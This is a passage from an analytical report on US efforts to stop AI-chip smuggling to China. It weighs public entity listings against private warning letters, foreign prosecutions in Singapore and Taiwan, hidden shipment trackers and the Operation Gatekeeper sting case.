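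Even a public order against a named company can fail to change its behaviour. BIS denied the export privileges of the Russian airline Azur Air in April 2022. The Commerce Department later renewed an order from September 2024, citing a pattern of "repeated, ongoing and/or continuous apparent violations". The airline was outside the reach of US police and already had the aircraft, much as a Chinese data centre already has its chips.

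### Flight, lost evidence and new names

People who learn that they are under investigation can destroy evidence and avoid countries where they might be arrested. In their case against Huawei over its business in Iran, US prosecutors allege that the company learned of the investigation in 2017, moved witnesses to China and destroyed evidence. The court kept the arrest warrant for Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, under seal, and Canadian police arrested her at Vancouver airport in December 2018. If prosecutors had announced the charges first, she probably would not have made the trip.

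Other smugglers can also learn from public charges what investigators look for. After reading the ALX complaint, a smuggler could arrange for payments to come from the company named on the shipping papers, and could avoid naming a freight forwarder as the customer. These changes cost money, because the smuggler needs a more convincing company with its own bank account. Exporters and banks can use the same details to catch less careful smugglers, so publishing a common trick probably does more good than harm. Publishing is harder to justify if BIS has found a new method that few smugglers know, or if the description could identify an informant.

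A smuggler can register a new company faster than the committee can vote on the old one. ALX's founders set it up 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips in the case. Larger businesses can reappear too. The United States listed the Chinese supercomputer maker Sugon in 2019, and The New York Times reported in 2024 that a group of former Sugon executives had started a server company called Nettrix within about six months of the listing. BIS put Nettrix on the Entity List in March 2025, more than five years after its founding. The rule on companies owned by listed parties would catch a subsidiary, but not necessarily a new firm with different shareholders.

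Listings work better against an organisation that cannot easily change its identity, such as a large manufacturer with known factories, than against a broker whose main assets are a phone and a few contacts. Each time the broker adopts a new name, BIS has to find it before it can publish it.

### How China responds

China's response depends partly on who is targeted. Nine days after Meng's arrest, Chinese authorities detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. They released both men in September 2021, when Meng was allowed to go home. Most of the harm fell on Canada, the US ally that had arrested her.

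A broad public rule can bring economic retaliation. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended its lists to companies owned by listed parties. Ten days later, China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons makers need, and Chinese officials cited the BIS rule among their grievances. The two governments then reached a truce, and in November BIS suspended its rule for a year while China suspended the new controls. BIS gave up its main legal tool against listed companies' use of subsidiaries for at least that year.

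China can also punish those who publish evidence. On the same day as the rare-earth announcement, it put TechInsights on its "unreliable entities" list and barred Chinese organisations from doing business with the firm. Other firms that study Chinese products may now be more cautious.

Not every Chinese measure is a response to US enforcement. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* describes a directive requiring new state-funded data centres to use domestic chips. The directive is part of the wider contest over chip supply and would make sense for Beijing even if BIS never named a smuggler. Listing one small trading company usually provokes little more than a diplomatic protest, so fear of retaliation is a stronger argument against sweeping rules than against naming individual smugglers.

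### The blacklisted universities

Some Chinese universities have been on the Entity List for years and publish what they buy, so their purchases help test whether public listing works. Northwestern Polytechnical University, in Xi'an, does research on military aircraft and missiles. The United States listed it in 2001 and tightened the restrictions in 2019, so that BIS now refuses most licences. In October 2026 the university nevertheless bought two Nvidia H200 chips for 874,700 yuan ($123,000) from Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, a little-known Chinese company, and posted the purchase on its website. Baptista (2026) found the record and reported it in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*.

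Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes a CNN investigation that found at least six blacklisted universities had reportedly bought restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, two of them in the previous few months. Beihang University, which works on military aviation, bought four A800 chips in April 2026. 德正 (2026), summarising a Reuters report for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, writes that Beihang had also announced a workstation with four A100s in March, and that the Harbin Institute of Technology had bought a Super Micro system with eight A100s in July 2025.

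The quantities are small. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that researches illicit networks, counted at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million in the purchases of Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. Suppliers often bundled them into much larger contracts. The real figure is almost certainly higher, because C4ADS could count only chips named in the documents. Still, one smuggler's reported order for 2,400 H100s was more than 40 times the C4ADS count. A few dozen chips cannot train a leading AI model, but they can support military research. One institute at Northwestern Polytechnical paid for computing on at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow.

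Renting is an even easier way around the list. In January the university's cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts for servers with eight H200s each, at about 441,000 yuan per contract. If the chips were available around the clock, the price was roughly 11 yuan, or $1.50, per chip-hour. Another contract, for the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, priced the less capable H800 at 10 yuan. These prices show no sign that a blacklisted university had to pay a heavy premium.

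The records do not show how the chips reached China. Smugglers may have brought in the H200s, or an approved Chinese customer may have imported them under licence and resold them. Nvidia could lawfully sell the A800 in China until late 2023, so Beihang's chips may have arrived legally, though a later transfer to a listed university would still need a licence. BIS would have to trace the chips' serial numbers to find out who broke the rules, and university websites do not provide these numbers.

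The list has nonetheless had some effect, since the universities now buy through intermediaries instead of directly from Nvidia. It fails where the intermediary has no American business to lose, as seems to be the case with Shaanxi Bosuan. Some other suppliers have more to lose. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia names as partners had won contracts since 2022 to supply listed organisations, though not all of these contracts were shown to include Nvidia products. A partner that values its access to Nvidia has reason to fear being named publicly, and Nvidia can end the partnership without waiting for BIS.

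Some evidence of military buying also comes from public records. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls* reports that The New York Times examined 3,800 procurement records and found about 500 attempts by military units to obtain Nvidia hardware between 2019 and 2025. The early attempts predate the chip controls, and some attempts may not have led to deliveries. Publicising such records doesn't expose a secret source, but buyers may stop posting them once they see the coverage.

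### When publicity encourages other violators

The universities' openness raises the possibility that publicity weakens a rule by revealing how often people break it. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, makes this argument about states and nuclear weapons and describes two ways it can happen. Under the "pessimism mechanism", a state learns that violations are common and concludes that breaking the rule will do little harm to its reputation. Under the "threat mechanism", it learns that a rival is arming and breaks the rule to defend itself.

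The model has an enforcer and two other states, A and B. State A chooses whether to seek nuclear weapons. The enforcer can see what A does, but B cannot. If A seeks them, the enforcer either publishes its evidence or conceals it. After publication, A can stop and escape punishment, or continue and be punished. B then makes its own choice. The enforcer wants as few violators as possible and, all else equal, slightly prefers publishing to concealing.

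Let *b* be B's own gain from breaking the rule, *d* the extra security it gains by matching A's weapons, and *Ω* the value it places on compliance. The model assumes that *b* < *Ω* < *b* + *d*. B therefore complies if it knows that A is complying, but breaks the rule if it knows that A has weapons. When the enforcer is silent, B has to guess. Let *p* be the probability that A has little to gain from weapons and so complies, and *q* the probability that the enforcer can punish A severely enough to make it stop. B complies despite its uncertainty if

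*p*(*Ω* − *b*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)(*Ω* − *b* − *d*) > 0.

The first term is positive and covers the case in which A is innocent. The second is negative and covers the case in which A is guilty and the enforcer has kept quiet because it cannot stop A. Silence rules out the case in which A is guilty and the enforcer could stop it, because the enforcer would then have published. The enforcer's best strategy is to conceal a violation only when A will not stop and B would comply if it did not know about the violation, and to publish otherwise.

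Carnegie and Carson compared this prediction with declassified US documents. American officials concealed what they knew about India's nuclear programme, and about Iraq's in the 1980s. They exposed Brazil's even though they did not expect to stop it, because they saw little risk that Argentina would respond by building its own bomb. In 1975 they thought South Korea would give way, so they leaked information to newspapers, spoke quietly to nuclear suppliers and threatened to cut loans and military aid. South Korea suspended its weapons programme in December 1976. The documents are strong evidence of what American officials feared, but weaker evidence that the fear was correct, since nobody can observe how other states would have reacted to the programmes that Washington hid.

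The threat mechanism applies poorly to smugglers, because one smuggler's success does not endanger another, but it applies better to their customers. A Chinese AI company that learns its competitor is using smuggled chips may feel that it has to buy some too. An honest reseller that loses orders to a cheating rival faces a similar temptation, as does a government that sees data-centre investment move to a neighbour with laxer enforcement.

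Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that pessimism matters less where people already assume violations are common. Chinese brokers probably know more about the smuggling trade than BIS does, so an official statement will not shock them. It might still affect a legitimate distributor that had assumed everyone else was obeying the rules. BIS can limit that effect by announcing both the violation and what happened to the violator.

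Concealment also requires BIS to know something that others don't. Often it has no such advantage, because a university has posted the purchases online or a newspaper has reported them. Under the model, publicity is therefore the better choice in most chip cases, either because the named company has American business and will change its behaviour, or because everyone who might copy the violation already knows about it. The main exception is a new method that only BIS has noticed and that it cannot yet stop.

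Secrecy also does longer-term harm, because once states know that an enforcer sometimes hides violations, its silence no longer reassures them. Iraq's hidden programme came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, and Carnegie and Carson suggest that such concealment helped persuade governments to give the International Atomic Energy Agency stronger powers. Exporters might likewise stop trusting BIS's silence if they learned that it had known for months that a customer was diverting chips and had let them keep selling to it.

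*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that governments often want to reveal a violation but fear exposing their intelligence sources and methods. An international organisation can help if it can analyse secret information and act on it without publishing it. *Nuclear Proliferation* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020) applies this argument to nuclear inspectors. No such organisation exists for AI chips. The Entity List committee partly fills this role within the US government, because it can rely on classified reports and publish only a name. A foreign government asked to seize the chips would have to trust Washington's account of the unpublished evidence or find its own.

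## What can the agency do without a public announcement?

BIS can warn suppliers privately or pass a lead to the government of a country on the smuggling route. It can do either within days, without the committee vote needed to put a company on the Entity List. But BIS then depends on the supplier or a foreign police force, and it cannot fully control what they do or whom they tell.

### Private warnings to companies

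In guidance of 10 July 2024, BIS (2024) described four kinds of private notice about buyers who are not on a public list. The guidance mainly concerns goods that reach Russia through third countries, but nothing in the four kinds of notice limits them to Russia. According to the law firm WilmerHale's analysis, *BIS Sets Higher KYC Standards for Companies and Universities* (2024), the duties in the guidance would probably apply to any organisation whose work raises the same security concerns.

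A supplier-list letter names foreign companies that BIS suspects of diversion, whether or not the recipient has ever sold to them. BIS began sending these letters in March 2024. They listed 700 foreign suppliers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024).

In a Project Guardian request, BIS asks a company to watch for a particular buyer, or for anyone who inquires about a particular product. For example, BIS might ask a server builder to watch for a broker who has been asking the builder's competitors for hundreds of AI servers.

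BIS sends a company a red-flag letter when an existing customer may have illegally reexported the same type of item that the company previously sold to that customer.

The licence requirement in an "is informed" letter applies only to the recipient. The letter specifies the items and the buyers or destinations and explains how BIS will review licence applications.

| Private notice | What the recipient should do | If it ships anyway |
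|---|---|---|
| Supplier-list letter | Check deals with the named companies for red flags, and resolve any before shipping | Not a violation in itself, but the letter can help BIS prove knowledge |
| Project Guardian request | Refuse or suspend a matching order and call the local BIS field office | BIS may seek a heavier penalty if it later brings a case |
| Red-flag letter | Find evidence that clears the customer, refuse the order or apply for a licence | BIS may seek a heavier penalty if it later brings a case |
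| "Is informed" letter | Get a licence | A violation, even if the buyer never diverts the goods |

The first three notices do not change which sales need a licence. If a supplier ignores a red-flag letter and the customer smuggles the servers to China, BIS still has to show that the supplier knew of the risk. The letter provides most of that proof, because it warns the supplier that another violation is highly probable. The supplier's best defence is a file that records what it asked, how it checked the answers and why it decided to sell. BIS expects the supplier to find positive evidence that the customer has stopped making illegal reexports, so the customer's promise alone is unlikely to be enough.

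Once BIS has sent a company an "is informed" letter, it only has to show that the company made the sale without a licence. In a criminal case, the company will struggle to claim ignorance of the rule because the letter notified it personally. Companies also have a reason to cooperate with Project Guardian requests, because BIS counts cooperation in their favour in any later case, even an unrelated one.

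### How the customer finds out

The 2024 guidance has no confidentiality rule for any of the four notices, so a recipient can generally discuss one with its lawyers, its distributors and even the customer, unless another law or agreement prevents it. But a company that tipped off a customer to help it destroy evidence could face obstruction of justice charges.

Publicly traded companies may have to tell investors about a letter that affects their sales. Nvidia did so in August 2022, within days of learning that it needed a licence to export its A100 and H100 chips to China. In November 2024, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop supplying certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and that TSMC had told the affected customers. TechInsights had found the TSMC chip in Huawei's processor a few weeks earlier.

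A supplier can also reveal the warning by obeying it. To clear a red flag, it will usually have to ask where the customer's earlier purchases are, and a smuggler who gets such questions can guess why. Suspending an order reveals less, because the supplier can plausibly blame a shortage of AI chips. But that excuse will become less believable after a few months, particularly if the customer's competitors are receiving their orders.

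### Why one letter may not stop the trade

A letter to Dell does not bind Lenovo or Super Micro. A smuggler turned away by Dell can place the same order with another server builder, which has no special reason to be suspicious. Dell has little incentive to warn its rivals, and its lawyers may advise against it, since competitors who agree not to serve a customer can violate antitrust law. BIS could write to every server builder and large distributor, but each new recipient makes a leak more likely.

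For Russia, BIS partly avoided this problem by advising exporters to check their buyers against the website of the Trade Integrity Project, run by the UK-based Open-Source Centre, which lists companies that have shipped sensitive goods to Russia according to public trade data. Any supplier can search the list, and BIS does not have to reveal its own evidence. This approach would be harder to apply to AI chips, because smugglers label servers as other goods and the trade data may not identify them.

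AI chips have far fewer sources than the electronics Russia buys. If Nvidia refuses to approve a buyer, several server builders may stop selling to it. Nvidia can also make checks that BIS cannot afford. In late 2024, it reportedly asked Dell and Super Micro to verify that their customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought (Fortune, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, 2025). Neither step helps with resellers who already have stock.

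Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China, is the best-documented example of a buyer being cut off without a public announcement. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) wrote that Commerce investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS did not add Megaspeed and six apparent affiliates to the Entity List until November 2026. For the 17 months in between, other suppliers had to rely on the press for a warning about the company.

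The records request may not have caused Nvidia's decision. Nvidia says it chose to stop selling. Senator Cotton (2025), relying on press reports, wrote in a letter to the Commerce Department that Megaspeed stopped ordering after Singapore and Malaysia began cracking down on smuggling that summer.

The cut-off also came late. Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips since June 2024, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, so Megaspeed probably made some of these purchases while under investigation. If BIS had enough evidence, it could have sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter that year requiring a licence for further sales. Megaspeed says it cooperated with BIS inspections and hired a US law firm to review its compliance, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department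 Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

### Singapore: the Aperia case

BIS can work quietly with a foreign government. It can share a name or a shipping record and leave the next step to local officials, ask them to inspect or raid a site, or let them run the whole prosecution. Local police can carry out searches and seizures that US agents abroad cannot, but usually only for an offence under local law.

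A country can act against chip diversion under its ordinary criminal law, as Singapore did in its largest chip case. The investigation began with an anonymous tip, and the government has stressed that no foreign state asked for it. According to SAYS's *Nvidia AI Chips Allegedly Shipped To Malaysia After Passing Through Singapore*, police raided 22 locations. They charged three men with fraud in February 2025. Two of them worked for the Aperia Group, a local technology business, and the third controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

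Prosecutors allege that three Aperia executives conspired between November 2023 and February 2025 to deceive Dell, Super Micro and Asus by telling them that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers (Chua 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). In July 2026 prosecutors charged four companies with false representation. Police also blocked the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei, now faces 11 charges and allegedly used more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds to buy a house (Alkhatib 2026, *Nvidia chips case*).

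In November 2026 the case expanded to companies that had bought from Aperia. Prosecutors brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, an officer of two companies that allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. At eight chips per server, a common design, that would be about 7,300 chips. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of fraud. Each charge carries up to 10 years in prison, and five people and six companies have now been charged, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The charges are unproven, and the defendants may contest them.

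Prosecutors may be able to win this case without proving that any chips reached China. In March 2025, Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the servers had gone to Malaysia and that it was unclear whether they had then gone elsewhere (Taipei Times, 2025). If Aperia told Dell it would use the servers itself and then sold them, its sales records could show that the statement was false.

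### Singapore: Megaspeed

The Megaspeed investigation depended much more on foreign evidence, and it went badly. Singapore's police and customs opened it in February 2025, without knowing that the US Commerce Department had been looking at the same company since the previous year. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that the investigators learned of the American interest four months later, on 24 June, when BIS carried out a voluntary end-use check at Megaspeed.

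Singapore's police interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, on the day of the check and impounded her passport. They suspected the servers had gone on from Malaysia to another country, contrary to what companies had declared in Singapore. To prove it, they needed records from the places where the servers came from and ended up. They asked Super Micro for information, but the ministry says the company's cooperation was limited. Singapore raised the problem with US officials on 7 July 2025 and has asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help several times since September 2025. By November 2026 it had received little help.

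In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. Koh (2026), in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*, reports that the authorities linked this to the limited information they had received. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company and barred her from returning to Singapore. They gave back her passport on 26 February, and she left the same day.

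The United States thus lost its easiest chance to question or arrest a central figure in its investigation. The joint US statement nine months later announced no charges against her. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since February 2025.

The American side has not explained why it gave so little help. It may have wanted to protect its criminal investigation. According to Stanciuc, US intelligence agencies also came to suspect Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, and they might have been reluctant to share files that could reveal how they got their information. Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage.

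### Malaysia

Malaysia's trade ministry said in March 2025 that it was investigating the shipments from Singapore. Cotton's letter cites a report that US officials found export-controlled Nvidia chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre connected with Megaspeed. Boxed chips are suspicious because they are easy to send elsewhere, but a new data centre may also have equipment it hasn't installed yet.

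In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. Companies must notify the government at least 30 days before they move the chips. A lead from BIS is now more useful, because Malaysian officials can check whether a particular shipment has a permit under their own law. In Singapore, police have to find a lie or some other domestic offence before they can act.

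### Taiwan: the Keelung indictment

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, have brought the most detailed case outside the United States. On 24 August 2026 they indicted nine people over a plan to sell 130 Super Micro servers with Nvidia B300 chips to buyers in China. They allege that 74 of the servers reached China. The defendants include a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and two sales managers at Super Micro's.

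Nvidia and Super Micro had stricter sales checks than most exporters. A buyer had to be on Nvidia's whitelist, identify the end user and agree not to resell. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from both companies had to inspect the site. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), the server dealer Flying Tiger Technology got onto the whitelist and claimed that a data centre run by Chief Telecom would house the servers. The defendants allegedly knew that the data centre had too little electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers. An Nvidia manager allegedly told the company that the required checks were complete, and Super Micro agreed to the sale.

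Fifty of the servers went to China through Indonesia, and 16 went there directly. Another eight went through Japan, where some defendants had set up a company, and then Hong Kong, according to Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). The authorities seized the remaining 56 in Taiwan. Prosecutors say the head of Flying Tiger, who is still at large, received more than $21.2 million from the resale.

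Eight defendants face charges of breach of trust and forging documents. Three people, including the ninth defendant, are also accused of using false invoices to divert about NT$39 million from Albatron, one of Super Micro's distributors. Under the charges, the companies are largely victims of their own staff and customers, which gives them a reason to help the prosecutors. Super Micro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees, but Singapore's account of how the company responded there is very different. Prosecutors are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for four defendants, including the Nvidia manager. That is a quarter of the US maximum for an export crime.

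The case also shows a risk of relying on private letters. If BIS had written to Nvidia about Flying Tiger, the letter might have reached the manager who allegedly vouched for the order. BIS can reduce this risk by writing to a company's lawyers or compliance department at headquarters instead of its local sales office.

### Control, evidence and politics

A local investigation can move quickly. In May 2026, Keelung prosecutors questioned three suspected smugglers overnight and won a court order to hold them incommunicado because they might flee, tamper with evidence or coordinate their stories (Focus Taiwan, *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*). The indictment followed in August. BIS has no comparable way to stop suspects abroad from warning each other.

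The secrecy ends once a foreign government raids offices or charges someone, and that government chooses the date. Singapore held a press conference about the Aperia case four days after the first charges. If BIS is secretly following other members of the same network, it needs to agree on the timing with the foreign government beforehand, which means telling that government about the second investigation.

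Governments along the diversion route have political reasons to keep their distance from Washington. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to take them into account. In April 2026, Minister K. Shanmugam told parliament that the United States had not shared any information about the involvement of Singapore companies or people in a March chip-diversion indictment, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls* (2026). A private lead lets such a government present the case as its own, though it is less likely to take up a lead from a partner that does not answer its requests.

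The FBI and Singapore's police signed a cooperation agreement in July 2026. The Singapore Police Force's *Signing Of Memorandum Of Understanding* (2026) describes its purpose as combating online scams, cyber-enabled fraud and money laundering. The stated purpose does not include export controls, but cooperation on money laundering could help with cases like Aperia's.

Acting privately can also cause political trouble in Washington, because outsiders cannot tell whether the agency is waiting deliberately or neglecting the case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury had wanted to list Megaspeed for months and that State and Defense agreed (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). Senator Maria Cantwell said that Commerce had suspended its administrative inquiry after Justice asked for the case. The letter from members of Congress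 cites reports that officials altered the investigation after Nvidia contacted Commerce. Commerce and Justice say only that Justice took the lead after the end-use check. Waiting to list a company can be reasonable if publicity would harm a criminal case, but Megaspeed had known since June 2025 that BIS was interested in it, so there was little secrecy left to protect.

Passing on a lead is most useful when the chips are still in the host country and local law clearly covers the conduct, as with the 56 servers in Taiwan. It works poorly when the missing evidence is in the United States and nobody there will send it. Before handing over a case, BIS should find out which American records the foreign police will need and whether the Justice Department is willing to obtain them.

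## When is it better to follow a shipment than to stop it?

Private warnings and foreign raids interrupt a diversion. Investigators can instead let it continue while they secretly find out who is buying the chips and what the people involved know, but the chips could reach China before anyone stops them.

### Covert methods and their legal basis

A hidden tracker reports a shipment's position while the servers are still in their crates, when chips' built-in location checks do not work. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that attaching a GPS device to a suspect's car is a search, so agents normally need a warrant to put a tracker on a suspect's property. A judge can authorise tracking for up to 45 days at a time. The rules are looser if the manufacturer agrees to the tracker before it sells the goods. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), the Court allowed agents to hide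 a beeper in a container with the owner's consent before a suspect bought it, but required a warrant to monitor the beeper inside a private home.

Undercover agents don't need a warrant to talk to a suspect or to enter a warehouse when invited. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS set up companies and open bank accounts for undercover operations if an official certifies in writing that this is necessary. A sting gives the suspect an opportunity to commit a crime, and if the defence shows that the government induced the crime, prosecutors must prove that the defendant was already willing to commit it. An agent can safely answer a broker who is looking for unlicensed H100s, but should not spend months persuading a reluctant distributor to sell them.

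In a controlled delivery, officials knowingly let an illegal shipment continue under their supervision. Police developed the method for drugs, and the UN convention against organised crime extends it to other smuggled goods. The convention lets officials remove the goods, or replace some or all of them, before the delivery continues. US agents can do this on their own inside the United States. Abroad, they need the consent of every government on the route, and each country's law must allow the practice. Hong Kong suspended its legal-assistance agreement with the United States in 2020, so agents cannot count on authorities there to seize the chips at the end of a delivery.

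Covert investigations often end with sealed charges, which need a judge's approval. Sealing the charges lets agents wait for a suspect to travel before making an arrest, as they did with Huawei's Meng Wanzhou.

### Trackers in server shipments

On 13 August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed trackers in some AI chip shipments that they thought smugglers might divert to China. The story, which ran in full as Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025), relied on two people with direct knowledge of the practice. Five others in the supply chain knew of trackers in servers from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro.

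In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. A smuggler who finds the large device may stop looking. BIS is typically involved in this kind of tracking, sometimes with Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI. Agents sometimes rely on administrative approval, but a warrant makes it easier to use the location data in a criminal trial.

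Agents may ask a manufacturer for consent to install a tracking device, or install one without telling the company. Dell said it was not aware of any government initiative to track its products. Nvidia said it does not install secret tracking devices, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Uses Secret Trackers to Trace AI Chips Diverted to China* (2025). Both statements could be true even if agents add trackers after the servers leave the factory.

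Customs officers were tracking shipments long before the chip controls. In 1985, officers with a search warrant intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it.

Fortune (2025) and other outlets repeated the Reuters story, but there is no good evidence that it changed how smugglers behaved. Some were already looking for trackers. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for them. The affidavit supporting the ALX arrests, which the U.S. Department of Justice announced about a week before the story, quoted an accomplice telling one defendant to look carefully for a tracker. Less experienced smugglers may have learned from the story to do the same. The story also came at a bad time for Nvidia, which China's internet regulator had summoned in July over fears that its chips contained "backdoors".

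Trackers have practical limits too. Smugglers who repack the servers may find anything hidden in the original packaging. Criminals can also fake a location signal. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* reports that cargo thieves have done this. A tracker that reaches Shenzhen gives investigators only an address, so they still have to find out who owns the chips.

### Operation Gatekeeper

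Operation Gatekeeper, a joint investigation by BIS, Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI, is the best-documented covert case involving AI chips. One defendant, Alan Hao Hsu, has pleaded guilty. Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong have pleaded not guilty, so the account of their conduct below is based on investigators' allegations.

Hsu owned Hao Global, a shell company in Houston. In October 2024 he paid Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 H100 baseboards, which are circuit boards that hold up to eight chips each. He told Lenovo that the end user was in the United States, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. The Wire China, which reconstructed the purchases from Hsu's plea agreement, reports that a courier flew the boards from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong.

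In January 2025 a Hong Kong logistics company, Fortune Global, sent Hsu a $1.5 million deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 more baseboards. This time Hsu told Lenovo that the customer was an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents detained the first 32 boards in Atlanta in February. According to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, the shipping information was incorrect and misclassified the goods.

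Hsu responded by changing his route to use warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with the name "Sandkyan", apparently an invented brand. In March a New York shipping company began declaring exports of "adapters" to an air-freight facility near Toronto's airport, and left the classification number blank.

In *Criminal Complaint*, the BIS agent O'Neill (2025) alleges that Gong organised the relabelling and sent workers to the warehouses through a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". One worker told agents that Gong never explained the purpose of the job, but the worker suspected that it "was not a good thing", having seen videos about the export ban on Nvidia chips.

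On 10 May 2025, agents interviewed a representative of the logistics company that handled the goods. They learned that 14 pallets were waiting in a New Jersey warehouse, 26 more were on their way, and two "engineers" would come to inspect them on 12 May, according to *Criminal Complaint* by Fox (2025), another BIS agent. The representative gave agents photographs of Nvidia baseboards and helped them identify the workers. The researcher Erich Grunewald told The Wire China that someone had first reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart", but it is unclear whether that person was the representative.

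An undercover agent spent about an hour in the warehouse on 12 May and watched two workers change the labels. When he asked one of them why in Mandarin, the worker said it was for "export purposes", then added that they probably should not discuss the problems with exporting. The agent returned with a colleague the next day and found boxes marked "Adapter Group". Agents then quietly moved everything to a warehouse under government control.

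The smugglers thought that the undercover agent had stolen the chips. In a group chat, they asked one of the workers to find surveillance footage and the number plates of the vehicles that had taken them. On 20 May the agent contacted a man connected to the buyers, and the man offered $1 million for the chips. He wanted inspectors to check them first and asked for a fictitious invoice to justify the payment, which would go to a bank account that the government had set up in Houston.

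Yuan ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company. He allegedly arranged for six inspectors, at least four of them his own employees. When an accomplice asked him to make sure they did not mention China, he replied "Alright". On 27 May undercover agents watched the inspectors open every box and check the contents against a list. The $1 million arrived that day. When three lorries came for the chips the next morning, BIS agents openly detained the goods. One member of the smugglers' group chat told the others to dissolve it and "delete everyone".

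The two weeks of pretence gave investigators the inspectors' names, a payment to trace and a connection to Yuan's company, all while the chips were in government hands. The smugglers had proposed the payment themselves, which makes entrapment harder to argue. However, investigators could not learn where the chips would have ended up. Fox identifies the Hong Kong logistics company as the customer for some of them, but does not name a data centre that would have used them.

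The open detention also produced evidence. After BIS sent a notice to the owners' lawyer on 3 June, Yuan's colleagues allegedly began to invent a purchase history for the goods. According to one document, a Colorado company in the paperwork was a shell that could not withstand close BIS scrutiny. Yuan warned a colleague that changing the documents might look obvious. Such messages can help prove that a defendant acted wilfully.

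Investigators did follow one smaller shipment. Agents had approached an employee of Yuan's company for help, and on 28 May he told them that its office in Sterling, Virginia, was storing Nvidia chips. He removed the Nvidia labels as the smugglers had instructed, then gave the labels to the agents. On 2 June a carrier collected the chips, 85 A100s, and agents tracked them to a warehouse in New Jersey.

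Agents visited that warehouse the next day and found papers naming a customer in Germany. One of the alleged conspirators had registered the German company using his Chinese passport. Soon after the visit, the paperwork changed and the chips were booked to Taiwan instead. BIS detained them on 6 June, two days before their scheduled flight. Following the chips had revealed a front company, but the visit probably warned the smugglers.

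The arrests took longer. Hsu was arrested in May 2025, according to KEDT (2025). He agreed to cooperate, according to Covering Katy News, and pleaded guilty on 10 October. Agents arrested Yuan in Virginia on 28 November and Gong in New York on 3 December, and the Justice Department announced the case on 8 December. The smugglers had known since May that BIS had their chips, but they didn't know about Hsu's plea or the new charges, which were under seal. Yuan is a Canadian citizen who lives in Ontario, and he might have stayed there if prosecutors had announced the charges earlier.

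The trial of Yuan and Gong was due to start in June 2026, but the judge postponed it without setting a new date amid a dispute over White House records, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that the judge then withdrew the demand for those records.

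### What agents stopped and what had already left

| Goods | What happened to them |
|---|---|
| 60 H100 baseboards, bought in October 2024 | Reached Hong Kong |
| 32 baseboards, February 2025 | Stopped in Atlanta |
| 23 "Sandkyan" items, March 2025 | Agents believe they reached Hong Kong |
| Other "adapter" exports, March to May 2025 | Declared for Canada, probably on their way to China |
| Chips and servers in New Jersey, worth about $30.3 million | Stopped in May 2025 |
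| 85 A100s, worth about $663,000 | Stopped in June 2025 |

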